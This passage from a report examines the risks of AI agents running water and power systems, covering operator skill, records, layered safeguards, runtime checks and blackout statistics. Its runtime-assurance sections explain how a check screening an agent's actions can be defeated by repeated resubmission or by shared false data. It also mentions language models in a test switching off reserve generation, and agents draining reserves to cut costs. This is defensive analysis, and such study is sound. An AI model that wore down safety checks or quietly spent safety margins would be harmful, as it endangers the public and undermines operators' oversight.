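Supporters of AI assistants reply that Bainbridge's problem arises when automation takes work away from people, whereas good advice can help them do it. Plant experiments partly support this. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to handle three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They analysed results from 87 of them, divided into four groups. Two groups of 21 had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. One of these also had an AI adviser that detected faults early, described their likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

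In the two simpler faults, participants with the adviser reacted sooner, recovered the plant faster and performed better overall. In the hardest fault, alarms flooded the screen while the reactor was at risk of overheating, and the adviser did not significantly improve the outcome. Participants who had only alarm prioritisation, which used no AI, were less likely to let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm than those who had neither form of support. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a real benefit from the AI. But Kroposki expects operators to need the most help in emergencies with too many alarms, and the evidence there is better for alarm prioritisation, the simpler tool, than for the AI adviser.

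*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulator and probably some of the same participants. The group with AI had a lower workload and responded faster, but the plant recovered about equally well in both groups. The abstract reports that AI improved situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, but the comparison between groups found lower awareness with AI. The paper also cites an experiment with 32 graduate students in which a support system for nuclear plants reduced both errors and decision time by 25%.

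These plant simulations are weak evidence about automation bias. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested settings as optimal, so their participants had good reason to follow them. A utility also needs to know what its operators would do if the suggestion were wrong.

The best evidence against Bainbridge's pessimism comes from *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), which tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. A widely used model predicts that more automation improves routine work but leaves people less aware of what is happening and worse at coping when the automation fails. Instead, the crews' awareness rose with more automation, and the predicted harm to their performance in failure tasks did not appear. This result deserves more weight than experiments with students because the crews were professionals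 doing realistic work. But a simulator experiment cannot show how much skill crews would lose over ten years of leaving the work to an agent.

### The alarms that stopped in 2003

Even skilled operators can fail if they don't notice that their monitoring tools have broken. This happened before the blackout of 14 August 2003, which left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

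Alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed at about 14:14. For more than an hour nobody in the control room realised that the computers were malfunctioning, although the company's IT staff knew of problems and were trying to fix them. According to the official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, a neighbouring utility telephoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or log of it. Relying on outdated information, its operators discounted what others told them. At 15:05 they lost another major line without knowing it, and their grid no longer met the N-1 rule. The cascade of failures began about an hour later.

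The regional grid operator, MISO, was also struggling to see the problem. Its analyst had turned off the automatic runs of a program that estimates the state of the grid while he fixed a fault in the program. He then forgot to turn them back on and went to lunch.

FirstEnergy's operators had nearly two hours between the alarm failure and the cascade. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded the operators could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the system around Cleveland. Most live measurements were still reaching FirstEnergy's computers, but without alarms the operators did not know they needed to search through them.

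The failed software was not AI, so the blackout can't be used to estimate how often an agent would fail, but it does show how dangerous a silent failure can be. An agent that summarises alarms could make such a failure harder to notice, because a fluent report based on frozen data looks just like a report on a quiet afternoon. But an assistant that compared the neighbour's phone call with FirstEnergy's empty alarm log might have spotted the contradiction.

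Bainbridge had asked 20 years earlier who would notice when an alarm system stopped working. A separate program can do this inexpensively by sounding an alarm when new data stop arriving. FirstEnergy's system had no such warning. Any utility that uses an agent to monitor its equipment should install such a program and show operators how old the data behind each report are.

### What a usable record contains

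Gradual adoption depends on good records of an agent's work. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), an article in the trade publication Utility Dive, said most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done or why. This is one person's opinion, but if it is right, most utilities are not yet ready to judge an agent by its record.

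Saving the agent's inputs and running it again may not be enough. AI systems are hard to reproduce because their models can vary from run to run and their behaviour also depends on data, configurations and policies, as Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, explains. A utility therefore has to save what the agent actually produced at the time. For the invented town's pumps, a usable record would contain:

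| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent read | Tank level of 63%, measured at 14:02; the demand forecast; the full text of a supplier's notice |
| Which system was running | The versions of the model, its instructions and its software, and the limits on its account |
| What it did | Each program it called, the results, and its proposal to start the pump at 55% |
| What the operator saw and did | The screen at 14:05, approval at 14:06, and any change or reason given |
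| What the equipment did | The PLC accepted the new start mark, and the pump started at 16:10 |

The agent's own explanation is worth saving, but it should not replace the other entries in the record, because a language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with how it reached its answer. The agent should not have permission to edit or delete the record.

Every device needs a synchronised clock. After the 2003 blackout, investigators had to work through thousands of data items to put events in order, and NERC recommended more recorders that take their time from GPS satellites. If the agent's clock ran three minutes behind the PLC's, the agent's response to a fault could appear to come before the fault, and an investigator might conclude that the agent had caused it.

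A commentary in Utility Dive advises utilities to ask vendors of AI network-monitoring products, before signing a contract, how the product documents each decision as it happens. Utilities may soon have to answer similar questions themselves, because New York regulators are auditing utilities' use of AI and see a risk in "growing dependency" (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

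A utility can test its record by choosing a past decision at random and asking an engineer who was off duty at the time to reconstruct it. It can also use the record to check whether supervision is working. If operators approved each of the last 200 plans within five seconds, they probably weren't checking them.

### Keeping people able to run the plant

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. Operators can learn how a process behaves on a simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so training also has to cover general ways of solving problems. Utilities could include bad advice from the agent in these exercises and count how often operators catch it. Utilities should not plant errors in the working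 system, since Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the failure rate would destroy operators' trust.

Practice may also make operators more willing to overrule the agent. *Understanding Is Key* describes research in which people were more likely to work manually when they were more confident in their own ability than in the automation. An operator who ran the pumps by hand last week is better able to question a strange schedule than one who last did so five years ago.

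Regular periods without AI test the whole organisation, including whether anyone still knows the passwords and where the manual valves are. Turning the AI off for one week a month would cost the average French wastewater plant described earlier about €2,400 of its potential €10,400 in yearly savings. The remaining €8,000 or so would still exceed the system's yearly cost of about €2,800. But running the plant without AI during a calm spring week does little to prepare staff for a storm, so they would still need to practise emergencies on a simulator.

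Showing operators the evidence behind an agent's advice has had mixed results. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three simulator studies with licensed nuclear crews. In two of them, displays that showed the automatic activity of individual controllers, interlocks and other local equipment appeared to improve performance. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures, much as an agent would, and Skraaning and Jamieson could not reproduce the benefit.

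Evidence also takes time to read. Bainbridge cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. A useful display would therefore be short. For a pumping plan, it could show the age of the data, the lowest tank level expected and the assumption most likely to be wrong. For a sample of decisions, operators could write down their own plan before seeing the agent's. This would keep them in practice and help show whether the agent was making their judgement better or worse.

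All these remedies depend on having enough staff. Suppose a larger town has 12 pumping stations, and one person can run three by hand. The town needs four people to run the stations without the agent but perhaps only one to supervise it. Filling one post around the clock takes about five employees, so keeping four people on every shift would take about 20. If the tanks allow two and a half hours for a takeover, the town can instead keep one person on duty and three on call within an hour's drive. A grid control room has much less time, so it needs more of its staff already at their desks.

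The town should subtract those three people's pay and training costs from the agent's savings. If it decides it cannot afford them, it no longer has a manual fallback, and its safety depends on equipment that acts without people.

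## Whether protective systems and automatic checks can contain a faulty agent

When engineers cannot fully trust a controller, they normally let it act only within limits enforced by simpler, separate equipment. These safeguards can stop most dangerous commands, whether they result from an agent's mistake, an intruder or an operator who approved a bad plan. They are much less effective when they rely on the same false information as the agent, or when harm builds up too slowly to set off an alarm.

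### A simple supervisor for a complex controller

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a monitor, a switch and a verified backup controller. The high-performance controller runs the equipment until the monitor detects that the equipment is about to break a safety limit. The switch then gives control to the backup. In Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

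Complete verification of realistic learned controllers is not yet possible, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). With Simplex, engineers can concentrate on verifying the simpler parts. The safety argument in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) concerns the check rather than the controller, so a utility could replace the controller without repeating the argument. A town could then update its agent's language model every few months and test mainly whether the new model still saved energy.

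Their proof holds only if the agent has no other route to the equipment, such as a contractor's forgotten engineering account, and if every action the check allows leaves the backup able to keep the plant safe. Few agents meet this standard, since Al-Refai and colleagues find that developers of agents for critical systems make limited use of runtime monitoring.

### Adding up the layers

Safety engineers rarely rely on a single safeguard. In layers of protection analysis, which AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, sets out step by step, they estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply by each safeguard's chance of failing when needed:

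Harmful events a year = dangerous commands a year × chance that safeguard 1 fails × chance that safeguard 2 fails

Suppose an agent sends ten dangerous commands a year. If the limits in a PLC miss one in ten, and a separate shut-off switch misses one in a hundred of those, a command causes harm about once every 100 years.

Kenexis, a safety consultancy, explains that engineers may credit an ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. The one-in-ten assumption therefore applies even to a PLC that follows a simple rule.

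Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* warns that this assumption may be too optimistic when safeguards share a component or a cause of failure. The consultancy Primatech says mistakes in judging independence are common, partly because a safeguard can be independent for one hazard and not for another. For example, a shut-off switch with its own level sensor protects against a false reading from the main gauge, but not against a power cut that disables both.

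### Fixed limits, interlocks and relays

The cheapest safeguard is a fixed limit on what the agent may request. In the invented town, the PLC rejects any pump start mark outside 55–75%. This catches a misplaced decimal point or a malicious instruction to set the mark to 5%, but not a bad choice within the range, such as 55% on an afternoon when firefighters are about to need the water.

Some limits are physical, so no software can exceed them. An Idaho rule published by Justia defines a "day tank" as one that holds no more than 30 hours' supply of a treatment chemical. A faulty controller can add only what the tank holds until someone refills it. The tank doesn't limit how fast the chemical is added, however, so a controller that emptied a full 30-hour tank in three hours would give the water ten times the normal dose.

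An interlock can prevent some of these overdoses. At automatically operated waterworks in Illinois, designers must wire chemical feeders to the pump so that the feeders cannot run when the pump is off (Illinois General Assembly's *Title 35*). Otherwise a feeder could keep adding chemical to still water, and customers would receive a concentrated dose when the pump restarted. The interlock works equally well whether the cause is a software bug, an intruder or a tired operator, but it does not prevent a wrong dose while the pump is running.

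Relays on a power grid also work the same way regardless of who sent a command. But disconnecting one overloaded line can overload its neighbours, so customers may lose power even when every relay works as intended. Relays can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, but a utility can't routinely rely on them to correct those mistakes.

### Two safeguards that failed

The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri, which did not use an AI agent, shows how an ordinary limit and its backup can both fail. The station pumped water up to a hilltop reservoir and released it to generate electricity. A programmable logic controller stopped the pumps when sensors showed that the water had reached a set height. As a backup, two probes near the top of the wall were meant to stop the pumps if the water touched them. On 14 December 2005 the pumps overfilled the reservoir, the dam broke, and the reservoir emptied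 in about 25 minutes.

Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, investigated the failure for the federal energy regulator. The pipe holding the sensors was not firmly anchored, and flowing water had pushed it out of line. This lifted the sensors, so their readings were more than three feet too low. Staff had noticed the movement by October and lowered the pumps' stopping point by two feet, but the error grew larger than that.

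The backup probes were higher than the lowest part of the wall, so water spilled over it without touching the upper probe. Someone had also reprogrammed the pumps to stop only if both probes stayed wet for 60 seconds. An internal email suggests that staff had set the probes that high to keep waves from stopping the pumps needlessly. An agent that runs a plant closer to its limits will set off protective systems more often, which gives staff the same reason to loosen them.

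A second measurement could have revealed the danger. Early in 2005, readings from a pressure gauge in the power station closely matched those from the reservoir sensors. The day before the dam broke, the gauge showed a water level 4.2 feet higher than the sensors did. A program that compared the two readings while the pumps were idle could have raised an alarm.

A second safeguard gives little protection if nobody checks that it still works. Three days before the Taum Sauk failure, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England overflowed with petrol. The tank had a gauge for staff and an independent switch meant to stop the filling, but both failed, according to *Buncefield*, a report by the British regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority).

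### Simulating each action first

Fixed limits don't adjust for current conditions. An extra 50 MW may be harmless at night but overload a line on a hot afternoon. A more flexible check simulates each proposed action and allows it only if the simulated grid stays within its limits.

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) tested such a check on a simulated 14-bus grid. A program that stood in for a misled agent made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials, and the check released none of them. Rafy points out that this shows only that the software followed its own rule, because the same model determined which actions were unsafe and which to release.

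The check did worse when its model of the grid was wrong. It accepted 5.6% of unsafe actions when measurements of customers' demand were off by up to 20%, and 30% when the lines' real limits were 20% lower than the model assumed. Limits could plausibly fall that far on a hot, still day. A utility could make the check stricter by assuming lower line limits, but the check would then reject some safe actions. The simulation also used a simplified calculation that ignores voltage.

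A check also becomes weaker if the agent can keep trying. Suppose it wrongly approves 5% of dangerous actions, and the agent submits a new version after each rejection. If every version is dangerous and the check's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is:

1 − 0.95^(number of attempts)

If a check has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting an unsafe action on each independent attempt, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to defeat the check, because language-model agents routinely revise a plan after a rejection. Wan and colleagues propose that the check first work out the whole set of permitted actions, without considering the agent's proposals, and then accept only actions from that set. More attempts then give the agent no advantage. A simpler precaution is to return to conventional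 control and alert an operator after two or three rejections.

Small risks also add up over time. In the proof by Wan and colleagues, the bound on total risk is the sum of the risks at each decision, plus any risk left in the design of the backup. An agent that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of a faulty permitted set, the bound would reach about 10% after a year.

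### Safe steps and slow harm

Actions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a power line has room for another 100 MW, and an agent requests an extra 60 MW along it from each of two batteries. A check that simulates each request separately will approve both, and together they will overload the line by 20 MW. The check therefore has to include approved actions that the equipment has not yet carried out.

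The same problem can develop over hours. A battery might discharge at a permitted rate all afternoon and be empty when demand peaks in the evening. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap in self-driving cars, where existing checks focus on whether the next manoeuvre is safe. Its method also tests whether a command leaves the car able to complete its journey. An equivalent check for the battery would require a minimum charge at 5 p.m. and reject any earlier action that made this impossible.

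Water quality can worsen even more slowly. If an agent keeps a town's tanks fuller than before, some water may stay in them longer and lose more of its disinfectant. If, for example, the disinfectant at the far end of the pipes started at 0.8 milligrams per litre and fell by 0.02 a week, an alarm set at 0.2 would take 30 weeks to sound. Readings at the treatment plant would stay normal because the dose leaving the plant would still be correct.

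The town needs regular samples from distant taps and a rule that suspends the agent if the results fall for, say, four weeks in a row. A faster relay or a better simulation of the pumps would not help. After a suspension, staff would still have to find out whether the agent, the weather or something else caused the decline.

### Returning to conventional control

When a check detects a problem, something has to take over from the agent. In the town's plan, the PLC goes back to its old rule for starting and stopping the pump. This helps when the agent is at fault, but not when the pump or its level sensor has failed, because the old rule depends on both.

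The plan also lets the agent use up time that people would need in an emergency. Staff need 85 minutes to notice a failed pump and start it by hand. The usual start mark of 60% easily allows this, but the agent can lower the mark to 55%. If the tank then falls by four percentage points an hour, as in the earlier example, it reaches its 50% minimum in 75 minutes, ten minutes before staff could start the pump. The lowest permitted mark should be at least 56%, and higher on days when demand could be heavy.

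Water authorities have long planned for automation failures. The Great Lakes-Upper Mississippi River Board (2012), whose members are public health and environmental managers from US states and Ontario, published conditions for running surface-water treatment plants unattended. A plant must shut down automatically on every major alarm, and it may not restart automatically. Its operators must be able to run all treatment equipment manually, and it must store enough treated water to supply customers during an interruption. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Chemical application* similarly requires staff to restart chemical feeders by hand after a shutdown, unless the health department approves another arrangement. If equipment restarted automatically, a controller might repeat the original fault before anyone found its cause.

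A power grid cannot shut down safely and rely on storage the way a water system can rely on stored water. If an agent that redispatches generators fails, automatic generation control can correct small imbalances while operators take over, but only if the agent has left enough reserve. Returning to conventional control can also disturb the grid. If thousands of batteries reverted to their default settings in the same second, the disturbance could be larger than the one the agent's failure caused, so their owners should stagger the change.

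### Why separate programs fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. According to *GURU* (2026), the main common-cause concern in digital controls at nuclear plants is software faults present in every identical copy. A spare computer running the same program protects against a broken circuit board, but not against a mistake in the program. The usual defence is diversity, in which different teams design the safeguards in different ways.

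In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested how much protection comes from using diverse programs. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Once every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases.

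The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, several programmers forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher could not explain them.

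The students were not experienced professionals and their programs were short, so Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not apply to other software. They conclude only that using several programs may add less reliability than it would if the programs failed independently, not that it is useless. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make the same mistakes there.

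The experiment has become relevant again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. A utility might ask one model to write three versions of a safety check, or ask a second model to approve the first one's plans. Either approach could catch some errors, but models can miss the same problems, as the grid tests described earlier showed. A utility should therefore not multiply two models' error rates as if their errors were independent.

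### When the check believes the same false data

Even a perfectly written check can fail if it uses the same data as the agent. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 requests, and a check misses one error in 100. If the two fail independently, one bad action in 100,000 requests gets through:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Now suppose that a tenth of the agent's errors come from false data that the check also trusts. The check misses all of these, and still misses one in 100 of the rest:

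1/1,000 × (0.9 × 1/100 + 0.1 × 1) = 10.9/100,000

For every 100,000 actions an agent takes, about 11 bad ones now get through. If the agent acts every five minutes, that is roughly one bad action a month instead of one a year. The table shows how much two possible improvements would help.

| Arrangement | Agent's errors that come from shared false data | Other errors that the check misses | Bad actions per 100,000 requests |
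|---|---|---|---|
| Check with fully independent data | None | 1 in 100 | 1.0 |
| Check that shares some data | 10% | 1 in 100 | 10.9 |
| The same, with a check ten times better | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 10.1 |
| The same, with half of the shared-data errors removed | 5% | 1 in 100 | 6.0 |

When a check relies on the same data as the agent, improving the check tenfold barely reduces the number of bad actions, while removing half of the errors in the shared data nearly halves it. In a simulation in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), a grid check that shared the agent's data approved 95% of unsafe requests when those data were false. A check that also used independent meter readings approved 3.1%.

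Wan and colleagues prove that no clever design can avoid this limit. If a safe situation and a dangerous one look identical to a check, then:

Chance of allowing a dangerous action + chance of refusing a safe one ≥ 1

If a check cannot distinguish safe requests from dangerous ones, allowing 90% of the safe requests means allowing at least 90% of the dangerous ones too. To avoid this, it must either refuse nearly all requests or use evidence that distinguishes the two. Such evidence can be easy to get, as at Taum Sauk, where a comparison that would have provided it went unused.

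### Separating the town's safeguards

The town's agent, its PLC and its low-level alarm may all read the same level sensor. If that sensor sticks at 80%, the agent does not call for pumping, the PLC does not start the pump and the alarm does not sound. The town could add a float switch, which rises and falls with the water, and wire it to start the pump at 52% without the PLC or the network.

| Shared cause of failure | Would the float switch still work? | Further protection needed |
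|---|---|---|
| The level sensor sticks | Yes | None for this fault |
| An intruder changes the PLC's program | Yes, if its wiring bypasses the PLC | Control over who can change the wiring |
| The power fails | No, because the pump stops too | A standby generator |
| The pump breaks | No | A second pump |
| One contractor uses the wrong tank height for every setting | No, if the contractor also positions the switch | A different engineer to measure the tank |

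Staff should test the switch by lowering the float and confirming that the pump starts, since pressing a test button on a screen might check only the screen. They should repeat the test after any change to the tank, the wiring or the settings. The probes at Taum Sauk passed their tests when new, before people changed the program.

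## Whether efficiency is gained at the expense of resilience

Safeguards rely on reserves, such as water still in the tank or spare capacity on a power line. An AI agent may cut costs by using up those reserves, which makes the system cheaper to run from day to day but less able to cope on the rare occasions when something large breaks. Other savings do not harm resilience, the ability to keep an essential service going through a disturbance and to restore it afterwards.

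### Waste and reserve

The French wastewater plants cut waste by using less electricity without treating the water any worse. In a power grid, an operator may keep a generator running at part load so that it is ready to replace a larger one, even though this can look wasteful. Switching off such a generator, as two language models did in the grid-planning test, could reduce the grid's reserve.

A utility can check whether an agent's savings came from cutting waste or cutting reserves by imagining that the agent stops working at the worst hour of the day, just as one major component fails. If the system would cope as well as it did before the utility adopted the agent, the savings came from cutting waste. Otherwise, at least some of them came from cutting reserves.

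Suppose two parallel lines supply a town, and each can carry 100 MW. If one fails, its power shifts to the other, so under a simple N-1 rule the pair can safely carry only 100 MW in total, or 50 MW each. The unused half of their capacity keeps the town supplied after a fault.

An agent could send 150 MW instead, 75 MW on each line. If one line then failed, the other would receive all 150 MW, which is 50% above its limit. A controller would have to cut the flow by 50 MW before the line overheated or its relay disconnected it. If there are two line failures a year and the controller fails to act one time in 100, the town loses both lines about once every 50 years for this reason alone. At 100 MW, the town would not depend on the controller, because the surviving line could carry the full flow.

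Grid operators already use fixed automatic schemes of this kind, and the extra 50 MW may be worth the risk, but that capacity exists only while the controller works. With dynamic line rating, by contrast, if a cold wind lets each line carry 120 MW, the pair can carry a total of 120 MW and keep carrying it if either line fails, provided that the sensors are accurate.

Water storage allows a similar calculation:

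Hours of supply = water in the tank ÷ demand per hour

A tank that holds 4,000 cubic metres and serves a demand of 200 an hour has 20 hours of supply when full, but only 8 hours at 40%. An agent might fill it overnight, when electricity is cheap, and pump nothing for the next 12 hours, leaving it at 40% every evening. The town would save money every day and notice no difference until a pump failed one evening. If the repair took 12 hours, the town would have no water for the last four, whereas a full tank would have lasted through the repair with eight hours to spare.

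### Why large blackouts are more common than people expect

Using up reserve would matter less if large failures were extremely rare. Large blackouts are more common than they would be if blackout sizes followed a normal distribution, as people's heights do. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) analyses 22 years of NERC records and estimates how many blackouts the western interconnection would have in 200 years. The right-hand column below shows how many there would be if the first two figures were correct but the numbers fell exponentially with size, as they roughly would if failures were independent.

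| Power lost | Blackouts in 200 years, from the records | With an exponential fall |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 MW | 810 | 810 |
| More than 1,000 MW | 243 | 243 |
| More than 5,000 MW | 45 | About 1 |
| More than 10,000 MW | 18 | About 0.001 |

The records imply a blackout above 10,000 MW every 11 years. The exponential curve implies one every 140,000 years, and a normal distribution would fall faster still. Large blackouts instead follow something close to a power law:

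Chance that a blackout exceeds size x ≈ C × x^(−α)

C is a constant, and α is about 1 in the western data, so doubling the size of a blackout only halves the chance. In *Large Blackouts in North America*, Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009) found that a power law fitted far better than an exponential-type curve.

Carreras and colleagues also multiplied the frequency of blackouts by their cost. Even if cost rises only in proportion to the power lost, blackouts above 1,000 MW account for more than twice the expected cost of those between 100 and 1,000 MW. The estimate is rough because the 22 years of data include few very large blackouts. Still, a utility that judged an agent by how many small outages it prevented would ignore most of the risk.

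### How a grid could drift towards its limits

*Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) offers a two-part explanation. The first part concerns cascading failures. The paper's simplest model has 1,000 identical components with random loads, and whenever one fails, all the others take on a small extra load. The results depend heavily on the system's initial load.

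| Average load, as a share of the limit | Further failures that each failure causes at first, on average | Chance that a small disturbance causes no failures | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 61% | Cascades soon die out |
| 80% | 1 | 37% | Cascades vary widely in size, roughly following a power law |
| 90% | 2 | 14% | Nearly always, all 1,000 components fail |

The danger rises sharply only once load passes a critical point, here 80%, so a utility could load its grid more heavily for years without seeing much change.

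The second part explains why a grid might end up near that point. Growing demand and the pressure to cut costs use up spare capacity. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines involved, which restores the margin. Because more blackouts lead to more investment, the two forces balance near the critical point. Physicists call this self-organised criticality, and their usual example is a sandpile that keeps growing until it slips. When Dobson and colleagues simulated a grid with both forces, the average load on its lines settled at about 70% of their limits.

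They then simulated better operation by preventing overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten were overloaded. Small cascades became rarer, but once the grid had adjusted to its new conditions, large ones became more frequent. Dobson and colleagues compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up and makes a huge fire more likely.

An agent that clears overloads would have much the same effect as the simulated improvement. If managers responded to several quiet years by moving more power or postponing an upgrade, the agent's success could lead to a larger blackout later. That would be the managers' choice, and they could keep the margin instead, but Dobson and colleagues expect this to be difficult because the economic forces are strong. They also do not assume that running near the critical point is a mistake, since customers benefit from the extra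 power the grid carries.

### How good the evidence for drift is

The evidence that large blackouts are fairly common is much better than the evidence for why they are. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, found that blackout records resemble the output of a sandpile model. Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, disagreed, using the same database. They also found a power law in blackout sizes, but about 30% of blackouts came in July and August, and the gaps between blackouts did not follow the pattern they expected from a sandpile model.

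Carreras and colleagues replied in 2016 that a slowly changing rate of blackouts would explain the gaps, and that the theory does not predict any particular pattern of gaps. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the gaps cannot be used to test the theory. Their own evidence that past blackouts influence later ones is weak. They measured this influence with the Hurst exponent, where 0.5 means none and a higher value means some. For power lost, it was 0.60 in the eastern interconnection and 0.46 in the western one.

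Longer trends are also inconclusive. Hines and colleagues found that large blackouts became no rarer between 1984 and 2006, despite great improvements in technology. This would be consistent with utilities having repeatedly used the improvements to carry higher loads, but other explanations are possible. They also could not show that the largest blackouts were growing. The 1965 blackout affected about 15% of the US population, and the 2003 blackout about 17%.

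*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) argues that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do, a rival explanation that doesn't require drift. When line failures split a grid into islands, the worst shortage is likely to be in the island with the largest city. In the paper's simulations of the German grid at moderate load, nearly 98% of blackouts involved only one such split. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) found that simulated blackouts can follow a power law or be either tiny or enormous with few in between, depending on how much overload the lines tolerate and how they fail. A simulated power law is therefore weak evidence that real grids behave like the simulation.

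Heavier loading increases the risk under the rival theory too. In the formula that Nesti and colleagues derive, the frequency of large blackouts rises with the loading factor, the share of a line's emergency limit that operators allow it to carry:

New frequency ÷ old frequency = (new loading factor ÷ old loading factor)^α

If the same lines fail in the same order, Nesti and colleagues' α of 1.37 for American cities implies that raising the factor from 70% to 90% would make blackouts above any given large size about 40% more frequent. They consider such effects modest, and suspect that local generation and storage, which help customers get through a blackout, may be a better investment than stronger lines. If they are right, draining local tanks and batteries to save money would be particularly unwise.

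### Strong against expected shocks

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, describe another way that efficiency can create fragility. In their theory, such systems perform efficiently and cope well with the hazards they were designed or evolved to handle, but they are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unanticipated shocks.

In the standard example, a forest owner who wants as much timber as possible cuts firebreaks where sparks usually land and plants trees densely everywhere else. The yield is high and most fires stay small, but a spark in an unusual place can burn a large area.

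In this theory, optimisation alone produces the weakness, without the years of management decisions that drift requires. The theory therefore applies more directly to AI agents, since an agent that optimises better could also remove accidental spare capacity more thoroughly. For example, an agent that had learned from ten years of coastal storms might keep all of a grid's reserve batteries charged near the coast and let the inland ones run down each evening. This would help in the next coastal storm, but the inland batteries could be low when a wildfire struck there. Engineers can add a margin for unknown events, but an agent that uses only records of past events has no basis for adding one.

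### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was the worst in Europe for over 20 years. The causes listed in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, show how a modern grid can fail in a way its defences were not designed for. The report does not list AI among these causes.

The problem was high voltage. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it.

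Voltage in Spain began to vary significantly at 10:30, and power flows later began to oscillate. Operators calmed the oscillations using an agreed procedure, but this reduced the load on the lines and so raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors because voltage had been low during the oscillations. Staff switched these reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected.

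At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada. Another 727 MW followed in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across several provinces a second later. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

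Several weaknesses had left Spain's grid with little margin before the blackout. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, close to the level at which generators disconnect, while Portugal allowed 420. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. Some conventional generators gave less support than the rules required, and many protective settings did not suit the grid's needs. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

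Both countries automatically disconnected customers, which helps when generation is short but could not stop a cascade caused by high voltage. The blackout therefore fits Carlson and Doyle's theory better than the model of overloaded lines. Lines had plenty of spare capacity that morning, so an agent that measured safety only by spare line capacity would have rated the grid as safe.

During the two hours after 10:30, an advisory agent might have warned operators that the voltage margin was small. In the last 24 seconds, no operator would have had time to read and approve a plan. But a fixed rule is enough to switch shunt reactors automatically without an AI agent, and ENTSO-E says the solutions it recommends are already technically feasible.

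Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. If the town with the 4,000 cubic metre tank had no standby generator for its pumps, a full tank could have supplied it for 16 hours, but a tank at 40% would have run out halfway through.

### When many agents act alike

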